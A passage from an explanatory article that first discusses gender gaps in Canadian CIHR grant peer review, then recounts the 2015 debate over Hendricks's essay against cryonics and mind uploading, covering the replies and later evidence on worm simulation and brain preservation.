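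| Type of programme | Women's success rate compared with men's (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traditional programmes | −0.9 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| New programme, focus on the science | −0.9 | −3.2 to +1.4 |
| New programme, focus on the applicant | −4.0 | −6.7 to −1.3 |

According to MDedge, a medical news site, the predicted success rates for the new programmes were 12.1% for women and 12.9% for men when reviewers focused on the science, and 8.8% for women and 12.7% for men when they focused on the applicant.

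The study also reports an odds ratio of 0.705 for the applicant-focused programme, which appears to compare its gender gap with the gap in the traditional programmes. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With success rates of 8.8% for women and 12.7% for men, women's odds in the applicant-focused programme were about 0.66 times men's. In the traditional programmes they were 0.934 times men's, and 0.66 divided by 0.934 is about 0.71. The confidence interval for the published ratio, 0.519 to 0.960, excludes 1, which is fairly good evidence that the gap was larger than in the traditional programmes.

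The evidence for a difference between the two new programmes is weaker. Their gaps differ by 3.1 points, but if the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about −0.4 to 6.6 points, which includes zero.

Witteman and colleagues concluded that the gaps came from less favourable assessments of women as lead researchers, not of their science. This is plausible, but people chose which programme to enter, and the programmes differed in more than their review criteria. The result also cannot distinguish prejudice among reviewers from real differences in applicants' records. The medical news site the limbic reports that Witteman and colleagues raised both possibilities. Women who have had fewer grants, papers and invitations will look weaker even to a fair reviewer, and adjusting for age and field does not remove that difference.

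Other studies complicate the claim that the gap disappears when reviewers judge the science. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* covers 15 years of CIHR's older system and reports that women's success rate for grants was 3.2 points lower than men's. For personnel awards, which support a person and not a project, the gap was 6.6 points. The larger gap for personnel awards fits the *Lancet* result, but the gap in ordinary grants suggests women were at a disadvantage there too. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, a study of 38,250 Swiss grant reviews, cites American research in which reviewers gave women lower scores for their research approach and its significance, both of which are judgements of the science.

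Ginther (2022), in *Gender, Race/Ethnicity and Research Funding*, found that most studies report no significant gender gap in funding and that women do as well as men at the US National Institutes of Health, but that Canada was an exception, with persistent gaps.

CIHR's own figures are consistent with the *Lancet* study about the Foundation Scheme. According to CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program*, women made up 33.8% of applicants but only 25.8% of grant holders before the agency acted to correct the imbalance. The gap arose at the first stage, where reviewers scored the applicant, not at the second, where they assessed the research.

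In April 2019, two months after the study appeared, CIHR announced that it would end the Foundation programme. The study was at most one influence on the decision, because a committee had been reviewing the programme since 2017 and CIHR also objected that the money favoured older researchers, large universities and biomedical science. CIHR's *Message from the President* (2019) set out a plan to move most of the Foundation budget into Project Grants. In the Project Grants programme and its predecessor, women had made up 34.2% of applicants and 33.9% of grant holders.

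## The 2015 essay on cryonics and uploading, and the replies

On 15 September 2015, six months before the open letter about grants, *MIT Technology Review* published Hendricks's essay "The False Science of Cryonics", which started a public argument.

A *New York Times* story by Amy Harmon had just put cryonics in the news. As Business Insider's *The industry that froze a 23-year-old woman's head is peddling 'snake oil'* (2015) recounts, the story described how a young woman, Kim Suozzi, died of cancer and had her brain frozen by Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona.

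Hendricks later mentioned another motive. Someone had built a robot and run it on a model loosely based on the worm's wiring diagram. Most of the model's other settings were random, but many articles announced that scientists had uploaded a worm. Hendricks thought companies selling cryonics used this kind of enthusiasm to look legitimate.

That explanation comes from an exchange with Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving a brain's synapses. Hayworth, whom Harmon had quoted at length, answered the essay point by point in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*.

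Hendricks made four claims: that a map of connections cannot simulate even a worm, that memories depend on molecular details that cryonics does not preserve, that a copy of a person would be somebody else, and that selling revival exploits vulnerable people. The replies are much stronger against some of these claims than against others.

### Wiring and simulation

Hendricks argued that if anyone could upload a brain, it should be the worm's, because biologists had known its connections for 30 years. Yet he wrote that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy". A synapse contains thousands of proteins, and its exact make-up determines what it does. Knowing that a synapse exists suggests that one neuron may affect another, but shows "little or nothing" about how. The remark about neuroanatomy appears in *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*,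 a hostile Fight Aging! post that reproduces much of the essay.

Hendricks's own work on RIA supports this, since the wiring diagram left open whether that cell excites or inhibits the motor neurons.

Hayworth replied that biologists did not yet know enough about how worm neurons work in general. If decades of experiments on other animals established how every type of neuron and synapse behaves, he argued, a researcher could take images of one particular brain, recognize each neuron's type from its shape, and look up its properties. Hayworth thought this might be possible by 2100 or 2200.

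Hayworth's best example was the retina. Some of its output cells respond to light at the centre of the small area they cover, and others to darkness there. He argued that a detailed map would be enough to tell them apart, and pointed out that working simulations of retinas had existed for two decades. This shows that "little or nothing" was too strong. But those simulations reproduce what retinas do in general, and Hayworth acknowledged that they rely on average connection patterns from coarser maps. Recovering one animal's memories from a map of its own brain is much harder.

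Hayworth also compared the brain to an artificial neural network, which anyone can copy by reading the strengths of its connections, even imprecisely. He added that electron-microscope images reveal a good deal about the strength of real synapses. But the comparison assumes that a brain, like an artificial network, stores everything it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and Hendricks disputed that assumption.

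### Memory and cold storage

Hendricks argued that engrams, the physical traces of memories, consist of chemical modifications, states of gene regulation and the positions of molecules inside cells. He accepted that preserving these in dead tissue "might be theoretically possible", but said that nobody was doing it and that the technology did not exist "even in principle".

Hayworth responded with laboratory results from the company 21st Century Medicine, which had vitrified half-millimetre slices of rat and rabbit hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Vitrification uses antifreeze chemicals to make tissue solidify like glass instead of forming ice crystals. After months at −130 °C, the rewarmed slices still showed electrical activity and could still strengthen their synapses, so cold storage need not destroy the molecular machinery of a synapse. The experiments did not show whether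 anything the animals had learned survived, and the method failed on whole brains, where the chemicals drew out water and shrank the tissue.

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation avoids the shrinkage by fixing the brain with glutaraldehyde first. Hayworth had examined images of rabbit and pig brains treated this way and could follow the fibres and see the synapses clearly. But fixed tissue cannot live again, and Alcor did not use the method. Hayworth largely agreed with Hendricks about what customers were actually buying. He conceded that in five years no cryonics company had met the prize requirements, even under ideal laboratory conditions, and that results from real cases often looked far worse.

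In *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading*, Alcor objected that Hendricks had confused the two, and explained that its default plan is to repair the original brain molecule by molecule, without any computer simulation. This is a fair complaint about the essay's emphasis, although Hendricks had mentioned reanimation as well as simulation. It does not answer his point about memory, because anyone repairing a damaged brain also needs to know how its molecules were arranged. Alcor added that no rigorous study had shown that its procedures irreversibly destroy the information that makes up a person's identity. The absence of such a study is a reason to keep the question open, but it is not evidence that the information survives.

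Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who refers to Alcor as "we", asked Hendricks for references. In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle recounts that Hendricks sent an unattributed comment, then a long, friendly email without references, and finally a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation. Merkle found the link funny because the foundation promotes brain preservation and had just given a prize to 21st Century Medicine.

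The complaint about references is reasonable, because Hendricks had called revival from such tissue "certainly impossible". But the link was more relevant than Merkle acknowledged, because the foundation's tests were among the few outside checks on cryonics methods, and the prize went to a procedure that Alcor did not use. Merkle explained that Alcor's method leaves the brain dehydrated and shrunken, and argued that future nanotechnology could read it anyway. He also concluded that the simplest explanation for the lack of published refutations is that cryonics works, but a simpler explanation is that few scientists have tried to refute it.

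A commenter on Ruzeil (2015), a post on the discussion site LessWrong about the *MIT Technology Review* essay, raised a different objection. The commenter argued that long-term memory cannot depend on very short-lived states, because people can recover after their brains have been cooled and starved of blood. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the heart for half an hour, during which the brain shows no electrical activity, and patients routinely recover. This is good evidence that memories do not need continuous activity, but weaker evidence that they do not depend on the positions of molecules, which may change little in half an hour in the cold. Another commenter pointed out that cryonics involves other kinds of damage, including hours without blood flow at body temperature, toxic antifreeze and cracking.

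### Copies of a person

Hendricks argued in the essay that even a perfect simulation would not help the person who died, because it would be "a new person who is like you". Hayworth thought this was close to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. He said nobody worries whether a laptop's files are still the same files after copying. He then described a person and an exact copy waking in identical rooms, one of which, chosen at random, will be blown up. He argued that because the two are physically alike, a materialist has no basis for thinking it matters which one survives.

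Hendricks replied that neither would be more real or more conscious, but that each would rather not be the one to die. An ordinary instinct for self-preservation is enough to explain this, without vitalism. He also doubted that such far-fetched thought experiments reveal much about future technology.

Neither argument settles whether a person survives as a copy. Two physically identical coins are still two coins, so the symmetry of the rooms does not prove survival. An instinct for self-preservation does not disprove it, since people could have that instinct and be wrong about what survival requires. The disagreement is about what makes someone the same person over time, and a better brain scan would not resolve it. Supporters of cryonics can also share Hendricks's view. The writer at Fight Aging! agrees with him that "a copy of you is not you", and therefore prefers repairing the original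 brain, which would avoid the problem of copies if it worked.

### Selling revival

Hendricks was harshest on the people who profit from cryonics, saying they "deserve our anger and contempt". Hendricks sympathized with anyone who would pay $80,000 to freeze a brain, and later told Hayworth that Suozzi had not seemed overly credulous or ill-informed. Hendricks was troubled that people making decisions at the end of life are easy to exploit.

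Hayworth agreed with much of this. He wanted the companies to stop offering services until they had shown in animals that their methods preserve fine structure across the whole brain, and he thought only regulated doctors should carry out the procedure. He also wanted the law to let terminally ill patients begin it before their hearts stopped. Alcor replied that it is a non-profit, that most people pay through life insurance, and that cryonics can be a rational choice without proof that it will work.

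In the exchange with Hayworth, Hendricks compared cryonics to space travel, saying that working on a colony on Mars sounds wonderful but nobody selling tickets in 2015 is honest. One commenter answered that preservation has to come before revival, since a dying person cannot wait for the technology. Because cryonics differs from a trip to Mars in this way, the lack of a revival method does not by itself make the sale dishonest. Whether it is dishonest depends largely on what the seller tells the customer and how well the procedure preserves the brain. Researchers can test preservation now, so Hayworth's standard is more useful than a demand for proof of revival.

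In October 2015, *MIT Technology Review* published an opposing follow-up article, which argued that cryonics deserved "open-minded discussion" (quoted in Fight Aging!, *On Cryonics and Preserving the Mind*, 2015).

### What Hendricks conceded, and what "connectome" means

Hendricks's reply to Hayworth was milder than the essay. Hendricks did not think the two disagreed about most things, and wrote of the worm, "It is in principle possible to simulate it, the connectome is not enough."

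Hayworth had asked whether someone with complete general knowledge of worm neurons could tell from a structural map if a particular worm had learned to avoid a smell. Hendricks called this an open question and cited an example from taste. In 2014 Ohno and colleagues had reported in *Science* that worms learn to avoid a taste when one form of an insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. Hendricks, who had not reread the paper, did not recall any evidence that the cells or synapses changed shape, let alone that the connections changed. As far as Hendricks knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope. Hendricks suspected that there are many kinds of engram and that many "could be non-structural".

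Robert McIntyre, who had helped develop aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, thought Hendricks and Hayworth were talking past each other because they defined "connectome" differently. In his reading, Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect to which, while Hayworth meant everything a researcher could infer from detailed electron-microscope images with full knowledge of how neurons work. For example, a neuron's shape might reveal its type, and the type might reveal that its synapses are excitatory. McIntyre agreed that a bare diagram could not simulate a worm. He asked Hendricks what detail a researcher could not recover from the images and that knowledge, and what standard of preservation he would accept. Hendricks did not reply in the thread.

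McIntyre's distinction resolves much of the dispute about wiring. The taste example still holds, because a receptor could move without leaving a visible trace in an ordinary electron-microscope image. But it is more a problem for reading a memory than for preserving one. Aldehydes link proteins together, so fixation might hold the receptor in place even if researchers needed another method to find it.

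Hendricks also told Hayworth that they had "no issue" with research on preserving tissue and had not dismissed any possible future technology. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the essay's final paragraph, which calls reanimation or simulation "beyond the promise of technology". In the reply, Hendricks argues more narrowly that a worm could be simulated in principle, but not from its connections alone, and that nobody should sell a service that relies on technology that does not exist. This position is easier to defend than the essay's claim of impossibility, and it leaves the criticism of the companies unchanged.

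### Comments after the essay

Hendricks returned to the subject in October 2016, in an interview for Vulture's *Could a Real-Life San Junipero Ever Happen?*, about an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which dying people move into a simulated seaside town. Hendricks said that reproducing a mind would probably require molecular detail from all of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons, but called this "debatable". Hendricks was less cautious about brains already in storage, saying they would never help anyone.

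In the interview, Hendricks also made an ethical argument that is not among the essay's four claims. Each person's sense of balance depends on a close match between the brain and the canals of the inner ear, and a slight mismatch causes dizziness and nausea. A simulated brain would need many such matches with a simulated body. Hendricks guessed that at least 99 attempts in 100 would create a conscious being that suffered. This argument would matter even to someone who accepts that a copy is the same person. Another question in the interview was how anyone could tell a conscious computer from one that merely reports being conscious.

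In March 2018 *MIT Technology Review* asked Hendricks about Nectome, a start-up that McIntyre had co-founded. According to *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, Nectome planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump in preserving chemicals while they were still alive, under general anaesthesia. It was not yet selling the service, but 25 people had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list.

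Hendricks told the magazine that "burdening future generations with our brain banks is just comically arrogant" and called the people involved "cartoon bad guys" who wanted to live forever at their descendants' expense. This moral objection would apply even if the technology worked. Hendricks had made a similar point to Merkle, writing that people help future generations by "getting out of the way". Whether preservation would be a large burden, though, depends on the cost of storage and who pays for it.

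Hayworth, who said he would probably choose the method himself if he were dying, also worried about Nectome. He wanted it to hold off until a medical journal had published the protocol, and thought the waiting list might already have crossed a line. After the story appeared, the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company, Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*.

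That June, Hendricks wrote a post for the blog of a summer school where they had come from McGill University to talk about worms. They wrote that they often tell people, to be provocative, that "if we can't figure out the worm, we can give up on everything else". They added that biologists had not yet "solved" even single cells.

### Newer evidence

Nobody has yet successfully simulated the worm. The blog post *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts since about 1997 and concludes that all of them failed. One of the latest is a 2024 model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University. Its builders tuned it to recordings from real neurons as well as to the wiring diagram.

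In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton ran a more direct test. They activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release signals that travel outside synapses. This supports Hendricks's claim that connections alone are not enough, but it does not refute Hayworth, because biologists would use experiments like this to acquire the general knowledge he had in mind.

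Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe the connectome as the "foundational blueprint of brain function". This description is also compatible with Hendricks's claim, because a simulation might need much more than the blueprint.

The newest evidence on preservation is largely expert opinion. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. One question described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses, "including the spatial distribution of key biomolecules". Asked how likely it was that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible someday, the physicians gave a median answer of 25.5%. Neuroscientists had given a median of 40% on a similar question in an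 earlier survey by the same team.

These figures are weaker evidence on the claim about memory than they seem, because the scenario assumes that the key molecules are still in place, which Hendricks said cryonics does not achieve. They are therefore of little use in judging current practice, in which preservation begins only after legal death and delay damages the tissue. Even assuming the molecules were preserved, the typical physician thought success unlikely. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% with the 22% of people who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside a hospital. They acknowledge that the 22% comes from counting patients, while the survey figure is a guess about something that has never happened. One of the three works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject.

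Of the physicians surveyed, 49.1% were comfortable with a mentally competent, terminally ill patient choosing to pay for preservation out of their own pocket, and 30.0% were uncomfortable. Most, 58.1%, agreed that helping such a patient could be part of compassionate care. Many physicians evidently do not regard the purchase itself as exploitation, but they were not asked about the companies' promises, which were Hendricks's main target.
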